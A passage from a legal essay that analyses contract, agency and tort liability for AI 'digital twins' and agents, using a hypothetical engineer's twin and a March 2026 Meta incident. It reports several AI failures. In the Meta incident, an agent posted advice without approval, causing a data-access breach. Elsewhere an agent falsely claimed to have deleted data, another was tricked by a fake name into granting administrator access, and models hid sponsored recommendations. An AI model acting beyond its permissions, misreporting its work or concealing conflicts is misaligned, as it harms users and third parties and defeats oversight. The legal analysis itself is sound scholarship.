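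Lord Mance's test avoids this odd result. A reasonable buyer of these parts would have known that $30 was wrong, so the company couldn't hold the supplier to that price whether Maria or her twin had accepted it. That seems the better rule for twins, because a company shouldn't gain a right to exploit mistakes by replacing someone who would have noticed them.

A court that preferred the majority's test could still reach the same result by considering what more people knew. In the State Farm case, Judge Murrah combined what several employees knew with what the computer did, and a similar approach would include Maria's knowledge of the usual price. The longer period over which *Quoine* considers knowledge might also help. If the administrator learns in March that the twin has been accepting mistyped quotes and leaves it running, the company can hardly claim ignorance when the twin accepts another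 in April.

The twin also holds Maria's old invoices, which show the $300 price, and it may have retrieved one before it accepted the quote. Calling this knowledge would be a stretch, since no human looked at the invoice. But the company chose to give the twin those records so that the twin could answer as Maria would, so it is reasonable to judge the company by what the records contain.

### California's AB 316

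California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence. If a plaintiff alleges that the AI caused harm, the defendant can't argue in defence that it did so autonomously. The statute would bar an argument like the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Suppose Tom installs one of the valves at his company's plant in California, and it bursts and injures a visitor, who sues the company and the vendor of Maria's twin. Neither can argue in its defense that the twin came up with the 10 bar figure by itself. If the visitor sued Maria, she might also count as someone who used the twin.

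The statute creates no new liability, so the visitor still needs a legal basis for the claim, such as negligence. It also preserves other defences and allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The vendor can argue that the company should have tested the twin, and the company can argue that Tom should have read the data sheet.

Foreseeability is probably the most important of these. A defendant who can't argue that the AI acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, and the two arguments may rest on much the same evidence. But the foreseeability argument, unlike the first, leads a court to examine the defendant's own conduct, including any earlier errors the defendant knew about.

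The statute concerns harm, so it fits injuries and false statements better than a dispute about whether an order is binding. The supplier hardly needs it, because if he can show that the software's yes counts as the company's, it doesn't matter how independently the software acted.

### The supplier's order

Under the tool rule, the supplier has to show that the company, through its software, appeared to accept his order. He no longer has to show that the twin had apparent authority, which is awkward to argue for something that can't be an agent. Much of the same evidence is relevant to both questions, above all what the company told him about the twin. If it never told him that the twin confirms orders, a court could attribute the twin's yes to the company and still find that no reasonable supplier would have taken it as an acceptance.

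He also has to identify the right user. No court seems to have done this for a twin, but UNCITRAL's factors suggest the following answers.

| Who set up the twin | Likely user when it confirms an order |
|---|---|
| The employer, which connected it to the ordering system | The employer |
| The employer, on software that a vendor hosts and updates | Still the employer |
| Maria, privately, to deal with her suppliers | Maria |
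| A stranger, from her public talks | The stranger |

In the second case, the vendor may control much of how the software behaves. It might replace the underlying language model overnight, and the new one might confirm orders that the old one would have referred to Maria. But the vendor isn't buying the parts, and the supplier has probably never heard of it. The supplier can sue the employer, and the Model Law doesn't affect any claim the employer may have against the vendor over the update.

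If Maria is the user, the supplier again needs agency law to hold her employer to the deal. UNCITRAL's guide states that Article 7 doesn't displace agency law, and recognises that someone may use a system on another person's behalf. The twin's yes would count as Maria's, but whether it binds her employer would depend on her authority, just as if she had typed it herself.

### Advice between colleagues

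These rules help Tom much less. The Model Law applies only to forming and performing contracts. UETA covers transactions between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs, and a question from one employee to another about a pressure rating probably isn't one. Even if it were, section 9 would establish only whose record the message was, but Tom's problem is that the message was wrong.

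Deciding who was using the twin is also much harder. The employer deployed it, Maria supplied the records, and the vendor built the software. When the twin confirms an order, the contract suggests that the employer was the user, because the employer is buying the goods. An answer to a colleague involves no such contracting party, and UNCITRAL's other factors support different conclusions.

Tom may have been using the twin too. He typed the question and acted on the reply, much as he might have used a calculator. When an engineer relies on a calculator that gives the wrong total, his colleagues normally ask why he didn't check it, rather than attributing the total to whoever bought the calculator. On this view, the twin's 10 bar was the output of Tom's own tool, and Maria was no more responsible for it than the author of a manual he had misread. That seems unfair to Tom if his employer told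 him to ask the twin instead of Maria and the reply came back under her name. But the tool rule doesn't exclude this result, because it presupposes that the user has already been identified.

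## What a software agent lacks, and proposals to fill the gap

When a court treats Maria's twin as a tool, it doesn't matter what the software believes, owes or owns. But the rules of agency law developed around people, and they assume an agent who can accept a job, form a view of what the principal wants, betray the principal and pay damages. Software can do none of this, at least in a sense that courts recognise. A claim by someone who relied on a twin fails for this reason only if it depends on one of the missing abilities, and many claims don't.

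| What agency law assumes about the agent | Rule that depends on it | What the person who relied on a twin loses |
|---|---|---|
| It is a legal person | Definition of agency (§1.01) | Little, if a person or company stands behind the twin |
| It agreed to act for the principal | Definition of agency (§1.01) | Nothing, if he can show apparent authority |
| It reasonably believes the principal wants the act | Actual authority (§2.01) | Little, if the tool rule applies |
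| It owes the principal loyalty | Fiduciary duty (§8.01) | Some assurance, but no claim of his own |
| It can be at fault | Liability for an agent's tort (§7.08) | Possibly his whole claim, if no person was careless |
| It has assets and he can sue it | The agent's liability for its own torts | A second defendant, often a poor one |
| It vouches for its own authority | Implied warranty of authority (§6.10) | A claim for cases where the principal isn't bound |

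### Legal personality, assent and belief

Only a person can be an agent under the Restatement. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* describes the cases behind this rule. In two of them, one court treated dogs as instrumentalities that a robber could use as a dangerous weapon, and another held that nobody can sue a dog. On computer programs, the Restatement's drafters cited only one article, according to which a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will or interests of its own and can't be a party to a lawsuit.

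Powell thinks this describes software that follows fixed instructions, but not autonomous systems that can handle events nobody planned for. The drafters left some room for that argument by writing that programs are instrumentalities "at present". Powell would recognise autonomous systems as persons in agency law, or at least let them act through a limited liability company that has no human members.

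Legal personhood for Maria's twin would do little for the supplier. He could sue the twin, but it would have no money unless the law also required someone to fund it. He might not even know what to sue, because, as Chopra and White point out in *Artificial Agents*, a group of communicating copies of one program could count as one entity or as several.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them act through human officeholders, whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for it. It is therefore more useful for the supplier to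 find the administrator who configured the twin than to make the twin a person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly separate a system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, and think that attribution can achieve the practical results that others want from personhood.

Agency also requires the agent's consent. In response, Chopra and White point out that Roman slaves could make contracts for their masters even though they weren't legal persons. This shows that a legal system can allow agents that aren't legal persons, but not that the Restatement does. Still, the consent requirement mainly protects the agent, who shouldn't take on a fiduciary's duties without agreeing to them. For example, whether a collector's broker took the job willingly makes no difference to an auction house dealing with the broker.

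The twin also cannot be Maria's subagent, a person whom an agent appoints to do some of the agent's work. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of a paper by Cheong and colleagues, explains that a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests first, and that software can do neither. The supplier would gain little from calling the twin a subagent anyway, because the main effect would be to make Maria answerable to her employer for the twin's conduct.

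Actual authority depends on the agent's own belief. Suppose Maria's employer sets the twin to confirm orders under $10,000 without telling outsiders, and the twin confirms one for $8,000. A human clerk with those instructions would have actual authority, so the supplier could enforce the order even though the company had given him no sign of that authority. The twin has no beliefs, but Chopra and White would look at what its instructions permitted and what it had the means to do. Under the tool rule, the company used its software to send an acceptance it wanted to send. The supplier should win on either approach.

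An agent's belief matters more when the instructions are vague. If the collector asks her broker for "something cheerful for the hall", a court can ask whether he reasonably believed she would want a particular painting. With a twin, the court could instead ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood from the same instructions and records.

### Loyalty

A twin can't owe loyalty, but the supplier loses no claim as a result, because an agent owes loyalty to the principal and not to the third party. He may still lose some assurance. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that human agents stay loyal partly because they could lose their reputation, income or freedom if they didn't. Software has none of these to lose. Its loyalty is also divided, because the companies that train, host and adapt a model all influence what it does for the user. The paper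 cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

Suppose a valve maker pays the vendor of Maria's twin to have the twin favour its valves. A customer who reads "I think brand A is better" believes he is getting Maria's opinion, when he is getting an advertisement. If he loses money, he has a good argument that the vendor deceived him, and he doesn't have to show that the twin owed loyalty to anyone.

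### "Agent or other actor"

Apparent authority avoids most of these problems. The definition in §2.03 refers to "an agent or other actor" and doesn't mention the actor's consent, beliefs or loyalty. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, apparent agency can exist even if the principal never gave the alleged agent any actual authority. So a software agent that lacks something required for actual authority may still have apparent authority.

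It is less clear whether a program can be an "other actor". The main evidence against it is §3.05 of the American Law Institute's text, which begins "Any person may ordinarily be empowered", though the section doesn't say that only a person may be. Its second sentence makes the actor's capacity relevant to the actor's own duties and liabilities, so a child who can't make a binding contract for herself can make one for an adult. The drafters therefore separated the power to bind somebody else from the ability to bear responsibility. A twin would be an extreme case because it could bind somebody else but bear no responsibility itself.

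A stronger objection comes from §3.11, which ties apparent authority to a reasonable belief that the agent acts "with actual authority". If the supplier knows he is dealing with a program, and programs can't have actual authority, his belief looks unreasonable as a matter of law. But the supplier, who isn't a lawyer, believes that the company lets its twin confirm orders, a sensible belief if the company told him so. The objection doesn't arise if the twin signs as Maria and he thinks she wrote the message, because Maria can have actual authority.

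Kleinberger's textbook doesn't resolve the question, since it extends agency law to "a party" who merely appears to have authority.

A court can usually avoid the problem by treating whoever runs the software as the actor. If a vendor operates Maria's twin and the company tells suppliers to order through it, the vendor can hold apparent authority because it is a legal person. If the company operates the twin itself, the message is the company's own under the tool rule. The words "other actor" are therefore most useful as a reply to a defendant who argues that apparent authority requires a true agent.

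### Treating software as a legal agent

Chopra and White go further. They think that as software becomes more sophisticated, courts might treat it as its operator's legal agent without making it a person. Anything the software did within its actual or apparent authority would bind the operator. They dismiss the objection that software lacks the intellect to exchange promises, arguing that a shopping website that sends the right confirmation and updates the stock records does a telephone clerk's job more reliably. They admit that courts would have to adapt the rule that an agent must be of sound mind.

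Chopra and White's proposal could change who pays when a twin behaves erratically. Suppose Maria's company has told suppliers that her twin confirms orders for valves, and the twin agrees to buy valves from a single supplier for the next 15 years. If the twin is an agent, the company can argue that nobody could reasonably have thought the twin had authority to make that deal. A strict version of the tool rule would hold the company to it. Chopra and White acknowledge that the difference disappears if courts add a reasonableness requirement to the tool rule, as they would probably do by asking whether the message looked like a genuine acceptance.

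*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) collects arguments for and against applying agency law to AI. Matthew Scherer thinks agency law suits AI because it has always dealt with agents who use their own judgment and sometimes disobey. Simon Chesterman objects that it stops being useful just when software becomes hardest to control, because the principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's authority and, with software, there is no responsible agent left to sue.

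Chesterman's objection is a good reason not to replace the tool rule. Chopra and White themselves expected that rule to survive for some time, on grounds of "convenience and justice". They also concluded that contracts don't require software to be a legal person, though they argue in their later book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, that it could be one.

### Replacing the agent's tort with the deployer's negligence

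The most serious gap concerns false statements, because §7.08 makes an employer liable only if somebody committed a tort.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would fill the gap with objective standards, which compare a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. They would require the people who design, maintain and use an AI program to act reasonably, even where a human in the program's place would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly. They argue that the law sometimes protects careless speakers so that people aren't afraid to speak, and that software has no such fear. An employer could therefore be liable for negligently using a program it had not properly trained or supervised.

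They also hold that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. This principle is attractive, but a claim based on the employer's own negligence doesn't fully achieve it. If Maria carelessly gives an outside contractor the wrong pressure rating, her employer has to pay even if it trained and supervised her well. If the twin makes the same mistake, the contractor must show that somebody was careless in choosing, setting up or testing it, and he recovers nothing if everyone took reasonable precautions.

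Suppose engineers at the company used to give customers 100 careless wrong ratings a year, and a well-tested twin gives 40. Customers are safer, but the number of errors the company has to pay for might fall from 100 to zero. The 40 victims could fairly complain that they would have had a claim if a person had answered them.

A court could help them by judging the answer itself. An engineer who reported 10 bar with a record of 6 bar in front of her would be careless, so the court would treat the twin's answer as careless too. Ayres and Balkin give this approach some support, because they want the rule for AI to match the rule for humans wherever humans are liable for negligence. But when they discuss defamation, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product and reject the comparison to a careless journalist. The court would then have to look again at how people built and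 tested the model.

The comparison with products has the advantage of covering more defendants. One company may train a language model, another adapt it and a third offer it to users, and each would owe a duty that depended on its role. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the system and keep correcting it, and they couldn't excuse a careless design by adding a warning. Users have duties too. Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that nobody could reasonably publish a language model's claims about someone without checking them, though better models might change this. If Maria's employer passes on the twin's claim that a contractor faked a test result, the employer can't simply blame the model's designer.

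Some scholars would use the rule that makes employers liable for employees' torts within the scope of employment. Cheong and colleagues think the rule fits software badly, because courts decide what falls outside a job by looking at factors like drunkenness and personal motives. *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests that it would be more natural to treat every malfunction as within the scope and hold the provider fully responsible. That would compensate the contractor, but the provider would have to pay without proof that anyone was at fault.

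A more modest reform would make carelessness easier to prove. Cheong and colleagues note that, without internal records, an outsider can't tell whether a harmful answer came from poor testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a trade-off it made to prevent something worse. They suggest courts might shift the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence. The contractor would show that the record gave 6 bar and the twin answered 10, and the employer would then have to show that it took reasonable care. Rivers did something similar in *Moffatt* when Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked.

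With that change, a negligence claim against the employer could give the contractor most of what §7.08 offers, but it wouldn't fully replace a fraud claim. If Maria lies about having checked the test report, the contractor can usually recover even though he didn't check it himself, but if the twin makes up the same sentence, he has only a negligence claim, and his failure to check may reduce or defeat it. He usually wouldn't have had a claim for damages against a human who made an innocent mistake, though.

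### Assets and the implied warranty of authority

The victim of a twin's false statement has no human agent to sue alongside the employer. That seldom matters, because the employer usually has more money, but it matters more when the employer isn't liable.

Under §6.10, someone who purports to make a contract for another person, but has no power to bind that person, gives an implied warranty of authority. She must compensate the third party if the warranty is false, even if she honestly believed she had authority. The rule doesn't apply if the principal ratifies the contract, if she gave notice that she wasn't warranting her authority, or if the third party knew she had no actual authority.

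If the company were bound by the supplier's $100,000 order and refused to go ahead, he could claim $45,000 from it. If a human assistant with no power to bind the company had confirmed the order, he could claim the same sum from the assistant. He couldn't collect it from a twin. Chopra and White think this matters little, because claimants don't rely on the warranty much. They are probably right about assistants, since few could pay.

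The tool rule may sometimes give the supplier a better defendant. If Maria runs the twin privately and it confirms an order in her employer's name, a court could find that Maria purported to contract for her employer. She would then have given the warranty, and might owe $45,000 because of a message she never saw. This argument doesn't work if the employer deployed the twin, because the employer wasn't purporting to act for anyone else. An employee who builds her own twin would be wise to block it from confirming orders, or at least to have it state that it has no authority to confirm them.

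### Agency law as a guide for design and regulation

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" without asking whether it applies directly to software. He identifies four problems that AI agents share with human ones: they may have information their users lack, exceed or misread their authority, serve someone else's interests, and delegate work to other agents. Employers normally deal with such problems through pay, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts these will work well on software, which isn't motivated by pay and may act too quickly for anyone to supervise. He proposes making AI agents easier to monitor, designing them to take account of people other than their users, and dividing liability among those who build and use them.

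This is useful to Maria's employer before it deploys a twin. It suggests, for example, that Maria needs a good way to see what the twin has told Tom. It doesn't help a judge decide whether the supplier has a contract, but Kolt isn't trying to answer that question.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly. They treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for engineering methods that satisfy it. Programs commonly deal with each other through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only certain kinds of request. One commentator worries that an AI agent might order a thousand pizzas by mistake, but a restaurant could set its API to refuse an order of that size. Maria's company could likewise set its ordering system to reject any order from the twin above $10,000.

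That would be a better safeguard than telling the twin to be careful, but the company also needs to control what the twin can send. The twin might still email the supplier, "Your $40,000 order is confirmed." The supplier might reasonably rely on that message even though the ordering system contained no order.

Desai and Riedl add that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. They want developers to include both in value alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable behaviour. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), found that the field had also given too little thought to third parties, such as the supplier. They also want software to give users explanations, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them. If Maria saw an explanation before the twin sent the confirmation, she could stop it, but she would then be doing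 some of the work the twin was supposed to save her.

Cheong and colleagues are more sceptical of the comparison with human agents. They think that no profession has established what a careful AI agent would do, and that software can't reliably report what it has done or always tell its principal from a stranger. They describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names when it still had them in the conversation, and another case in which a fake display name was enough to obtain administrator access. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that the analogy with agency law "invites misplaced reliance", because consumers may assume that software owes them loyalty and takes responsibility for its actions.

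That is a good reason to be careful about calling a twin someone's agent, but apparent authority is still worth keeping because it helps courts decide who should pay when people rely on appearances. If Maria's company introduces the twin as her trusted representative and the supplier trusts it too much, the company helped cause the mistake.

### Authenticated delegation

Much of the supplier's difficulty is that he can't see what Maria or her employer has allowed the twin to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show him by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, technical standards that already let a calendar app read someone's airline bookings or let people sign in to many websites with one account. The supplier could then verify that he was dealing with software, whom it was acting for, and what that person had permitted.

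The system relies on tokens, which are small digital records with a signature that other computers can check. For Maria's twin, it would work like this:

1. Maria signs in to an identity provider, such as her company's login service. The provider issues a token that records who she is.
2. She registers the twin with the provider. A second token identifies the software and can list its abilities and limitations.
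3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the twin may do on her behalf. It also gives an expiry date or a way to check whether she has withdrawn her permission.
4. The twin presents these credentials to the supplier's system, which verifies them before it accepts a confirmation.

South and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for apparent authority. The delegation token would also be excellent evidence of apparent authority, because it is a manifestation by Maria that the supplier receives before he acts. The token protects Maria too. In *Kidd*, the singer couldn't have known about the agent's secret instructions, but a supplier who receives a token showing a $10,000 limit can't reasonably rely on a confirmation for $40,000. If Maria resigns, the company can cancel the token, and a supplier whose system checks it will learn that the twin's authority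 has ended.

The token shows only what Maria permitted, and she can't pass on authority she doesn't have. For a very large order, the supplier would need a credential from the company, or at least its confirmation of Maria's own authority.

South and colleagues also compare their system with the security procedures that companies can agree on under UETA. Suppose the company and the supplier agree to check a signed copy of every order, and a transmission error changes an order from 100 parts to 1,000. If the supplier skips a check that would have caught the error, the company may be able to avoid the error's effect.

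Limiting which files and systems a twin may use is easier than defining which tasks it may perform. A database can reliably block access to a file, but people can disagree about what "answer routine questions about valves" covers. South and colleagues suggest that a person write such limits in ordinary language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and then approve the result. They acknowledge that the model may mistranslate the instruction and the person may not notice. People who receive too many requests for approval also tend to stop reading them.

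Even perfect permissions do little to control what a twin says. Maria's twin could open only the files it was allowed to, find a rating of 6 bar, and still report 10.

If Tom had received these credentials with the twin's yes, he would have known that software had written the answer, that Maria had allowed it to answer questions about valves, and that her permission was still in force. He might also have learned about the twin's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a medical AI agent that can read only text and therefore misses a specialist's video assessment. Similarly, if Maria's rating had been on a scanned drawing, Tom might have checked the drawing after reading in a token that the twin couldn't read images.

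Otherwise, Tom would probably have ordered the valves anyway. The answer came from the right software and was within its permitted scope, so every check would have passed, which might have made him more confident. If he were an outside contractor, the credentials would help him prove that Maria had invited him to use the twin, but he would still have to prove that someone had been careless about the figure.

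## The Meta forum incident: a colleague relies on a software agent's advice

No court seems to have ruled on a loss like Tom's, but something similar happened at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked an in-house software agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours some staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see.

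### What happened at Meta

The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and Meta's incident report. The tool was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can answer questions and carry out tasks on a user's computer. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Much of the remaining detail comes from a Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

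Clayton said the employee knew they were dealing with a bot. The post had a disclaimer in its footer, and the employee's own reply in the thread showed they understood this. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also reports that the post carried an AI label. The press reports don't identify the account that posted it. It may have gone out under the engineer's name with a label underneath, or under the tool's name, and a reader might well have trusted a post under the engineer's name more.

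Meta maintained that the agent had only answered a question. Clayton said that the breach would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, takes this as an attempt to shift the blame to human error. That seems a fair reading. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's own report found that unspecified issues besides the bad advice contributed to the breach. If one of them was a weak control on who could open the data, Meta can't fairly blame the whole breach on one engineer's failure to check.

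Whether the engineer who consulted the agent was careless depends on who had let it post without a person's approval. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) recommends looking at the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that a company or employee gave an AI agent. If Meta set it up that way for everyone, the engineer did little wrong by asking it a question. If the engineer had switched off a confirmation step to save time, they would share the responsibility. The Verge adds that the engineer may have been planning to post the answer anyway.

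Clayton said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access. As far as anyone has reported, the harm fell on Meta itself, as it does on Tom's employer.

### If the answer had come from a twin

Meta's software was an assistant, not a digital twin. It was supposed to show its analysis only to the engineer who had asked for it, so it went beyond its task when it answered somebody else. The engineer can fairly object that the answer was meant only for them. A twin is supposed to answer other people, so Maria couldn't make that objection if she had switched one on for her colleagues, even though she knew nothing about Tom's question.

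An AI label and a disclaimer give readers little reason to think that a particular engineer agrees with the advice. If a twin of Meta's leading expert on data access had posted the same words under her name, the reader could reasonably have thought that the advice reflected her experience, and might have skipped a check that they would have made on an ordinary bot's answer. The label "This is a twin" would reveal that software had written the answer, but it would also suggest that the answer was hers.

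After an incident with an assistant, investigators would start with what the engineer typed and what the tool had permission to do. If the software were an expert's twin, they would have to establish which of her records it had used, who had supplied them, and whether she had seen it make similar mistakes before.

### When everyone works for the same company

The supplier is an outsider who wants to hold a company to what its twin told him. Tom has no such claim because he lost no money. If anyone sues over the $60,000, it will be the company, which might sue Tom or Maria.

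Apparent authority is therefore little use to him, because he needs a defence. The twin's answer can still give him one. If the answer counts as the company's own statement, the company told him that the valve could take 10 bar, and it can hardly blame him for believing that unless he had reason to doubt it. If it counts as Maria's statement, one employee misled another, and the company has to consider what each of them should have done.

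Tom might also argue that he had actual authority to buy the valves. Under §2.01, he needed to believe reasonably, from what his employer had conveyed to him, that it wanted him to place the order. If buying valves is part of his job, he had that authority before he asked the twin anything. The twin's answer didn't add to it, because the answer was about a valve's pressure rating, not his employer's wishes. If he had authority, he didn't break his duty to stay within it (§8.09), but he could still have broken his separate duty to use the care that agents normally show in similar circumstances (§8.08).

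The twin's answer matters more if it amounts to an instruction. Suppose Tom needs approval from Maria, his supervisor, for any order above $10,000, and the company has announced that she now gives approvals through her twin. He asks the twin, which answers, "Yes, order 200." Under the American Law Institute's §8.09, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". Maria is a person, although her twin is not, and Tom believes that the approval is hers. The test is whether his belief is reasonable, and here it is, so he would have actual authority to place the order even though Maria had never heard of it. He would lose that authority if he knew that the twin had produced false approvals before.

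The employee at Meta was closer to Tom's original situation. Meta had presumably given them the power to change the system, since the change took effect, but the forum post was advice. Meta provided the forum and the agent, so the employee could reasonably believe that Meta allowed staff to use the agent's suggestions. With a disclaimer at the foot of the post, it would be much harder to believe that Meta wanted anyone to follow this suggestion without checking it.

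### If Maria set up the twin

Whether Maria owes the company anything depends partly on how the twin came to answer questions. Perhaps she was tired of explaining the same valves to different people, so on her own initiative she built a twin from her files and sent the link to her team.

On one reading, the twin resembles a subagent (§3.15). Suppose the art collector's broker falls ill on the day of the auction and sends his nephew to bid, and the nephew carelessly buys the wrong painting. The broker is responsible to the collector for the mistake, even if he chose his nephew with care and gave him clear instructions. If a court treated the twin the same way, Maria would be responsible to her employer for the wrong rating even if she had tested the twin thoroughly.

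Since software can't be a subagent, a court would have to extend the rule by analogy. It would also have to ask whether Maria had authority to delegate the work, because §3.15 lets an agent appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. If the company had forbidden homemade twins, she had no actual authority. The company could then make the simpler claim that she disobeyed its instructions, but it would still have to show that her disobedience caused the loss.

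Even if the company had allowed homemade twins, the broker would be a poor comparison. He runs his own business and has promised the collector a service, so he can't reduce his responsibility by sending somebody else. But when a manager hires an assistant for the company, the assistant normally works for the company too, and the manager doesn't guarantee everything the assistant does. A twin that Maria builds from company records to help company staff is more like that assistant than like the broker's nephew.

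The subagent reading works better for someone who sells answers and keeps the proceeds. A freelance engineer who has promised to handle the company's technical questions, and has a twin answer them instead, is much like the broker. Some employees may be in nearly the same position. Mortgage Professional America reports that Bloor Research pays its people for outcomes rather than time, so a twin that brings in business earns its owner more. Someone who earns extra from a twin's work has less reason to object to paying for its bad answers.

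For an engineer on an ordinary salary, it would be fairer to ask whether she was careless. For example, she might have loaded an old file or sent out the link before testing the twin on a few ratings she knew. If she did neither and the twin still misread a clear record, she shouldn't owe her employer $60,000 for trying to save her colleagues some time.

### If the employer imposed the twin

Companies can also give every employee a twin, as Viven's customers do. If Maria didn't choose the software and can't switch it off, the twin resembles a coagent, another agent of the same principal, such as a fellow engineer. An employee isn't liable for a coagent's mistakes simply because they work together.

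Seniority doesn't normally change this. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a couple who accused a real-estate salesman of racial discrimination sued Meyer, the president and only shareholder of the salesman's company. The US Supreme Court held that the federal Fair Housing Act follows ordinary agency principles, under which a company is normally liable without fault for what its salesman does, but its officers and owners are not. If an owner isn't normally liable for the wrongs of a salesman who works under him, it is hard to see why Maria should be liable for software that her employer installed.

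She would still answer for her own mistakes. Suppose she saw in the log that the twin had twice misread a pressure rating, and she told nobody. To hold her responsible, the company would have to prove that a careful engineer would have reported the errors, and that a report would have led it to correct the twin before Tom asked his question. Her silence might have made no difference if the vendor would have needed three months to fix the fault and Tom ordered the next day, unless the company would have switched the twin off in the meantime.

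The company might reply that Maria had agreed to have a twin, but that shouldn't count for much if she had little choice. In *AI 'digital Twins' In The Workplace*, Brennan (2026) thinks an employee who refuses to help create a twin is unlikely to commit a fundamental breach of contract under English law, unless her contract clearly requires her to cooperate. An employer who tries to force her may face a claim for constructive dismissal, in which an employee resigns over the employer's serious breach and the law treats her as dismissed. But many employees won't know this and will agree because their manager asked, which doesn't amount to promising that the twin's answers will be right.

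Many twins will fall between these two cases. The company may supply the software while Maria decides which subjects it covers and who can use it. It would then be sensible to hold each responsible for what they controlled. If the software misread an accurate file, the company would be responsible. If Maria opened her twin to questions about valves when she knew her valve files were five years out of date, she would be partly responsible.

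### When an outsider is hurt

Suppose again that Tom installs one of the valves, and it bursts and injures a visitor to the plant. The visitor can sue the company for Tom's carelessness, because Tom was doing his job. The company or its insurer would normally pay, and might then try to recover the money from Tom. English and Californian law differ sharply on whether that is allowed.

The English case is *Lister v. Romford Ice and Cold Storage*. In January 1949 a lorry driver named Lister reversed in a yard and knocked down his father, who worked as his mate and was employed by the same company. The father won £1,600 and costs from the company. Its insurers paid, then sued the son in the company's name without asking the company.

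In 1956 the House of Lords held that Lister had to pay. The judges all agreed that an employee owes his employer a contractual duty to take care, and that Lister had broken his. They decided by three to two that his contract contained no unwritten term that his employer would protect him through insurance. Lord Justice Denning had taken Lister's side in the Court of Appeal. He thought that the business should bear the risk of an employee's mistake, "especially when he is working his master's machine". The same argument could apply to Tom, who was using his employer's twin.

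The decision alarmed people enough that the government set up a committee, which published its report as *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (Ministry of Labour and National Service, 1959). The committee found that employers had hardly ever used this right. A reasonable employer expects some carelessness and doesn't make its staff pay for it, and after serious misconduct it usually dismisses the person without suing. In one of the few cases, a court ordered a crane driver in Sunderland to repay £110 at £1 a month. Most insurers had also accepted a "gentleman's agreement" not to pursue a claim against an employee for injuring a fellow employee unless the employer consented or there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

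LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice* still describes the case as good law, so an English employer could in principle rely on it against Tom. If the visitor's claim cost the company £100,000, it could sue Tom for the whole sum, arguing that a careful engineer would have read the data sheet. Tom would reply that the company had told him to ask the twin. If it had, a court might well find that he took reasonable care, and the company's claim would fail without the court having to depart from *Lister*.

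The committee also discussed *Harvey v. O'Dell*, which may help Maria. A storekeeper caused an accident while giving a fellow employee a lift in his motorcycle sidecar. The judge held that the storekeeper had been acting in the course of his employment, so the employer was liable to the passenger. But the company hadn't hired him to drive, so his contract didn't oblige him to repay it for bad driving. Similarly, if Maria's company hired her to design pipework, she might argue that she never promised to run an information service. The storekeeper's estate still had to pay, under a statute that lets one wrongdoer recover from another when both are liable for the same harm. That statute wouldn't help a company that had only wasted its own money on valves, because there would be no injured person to whom both the company and its employee were liable.

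In California, by contrast, section 2802 of the Labor Code requires an employer to indemnify an employee for necessary expenses and losses that directly result from doing the job or obeying the employer's directions. If the injured visitor sued Tom personally and won $100,000, the company would normally have to reimburse Tom, and an employment contract can't take that right away (section 2804). Section 2802 also covers directions that turn out to be unlawful, unless the employee believed they were unlawful when obeying them. The British committee had considered a roughly similar law and thought it the least objectionable way to legislate, but saw no practical problem to solve.

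Section 2802 could also protect Maria. If an outside contractor sued her over a false rating from a twin that the company had put in her name, the company should have to cover what the case cost her. She would find it harder to recover if she had built the twin privately and used it to confirm orders outside her job, since the loss would not be a direct consequence of her duties.

The section is less decisive when the money spent was the employer's. Tom spent none of his own on the useless valves, so he has nothing to claim back unless the company makes him pay. Another section, 2865, makes an employee liable to the employer for damage caused by "a culpable degree of negligence". The company would rely on that, and Tom would reply that he had done his job the way the company told him to. The word "culpable" suggests that an ordinary slip isn't enough, and believing a tool the company recommended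 looks like an ordinary slip at most.

### What employment lawyers expect

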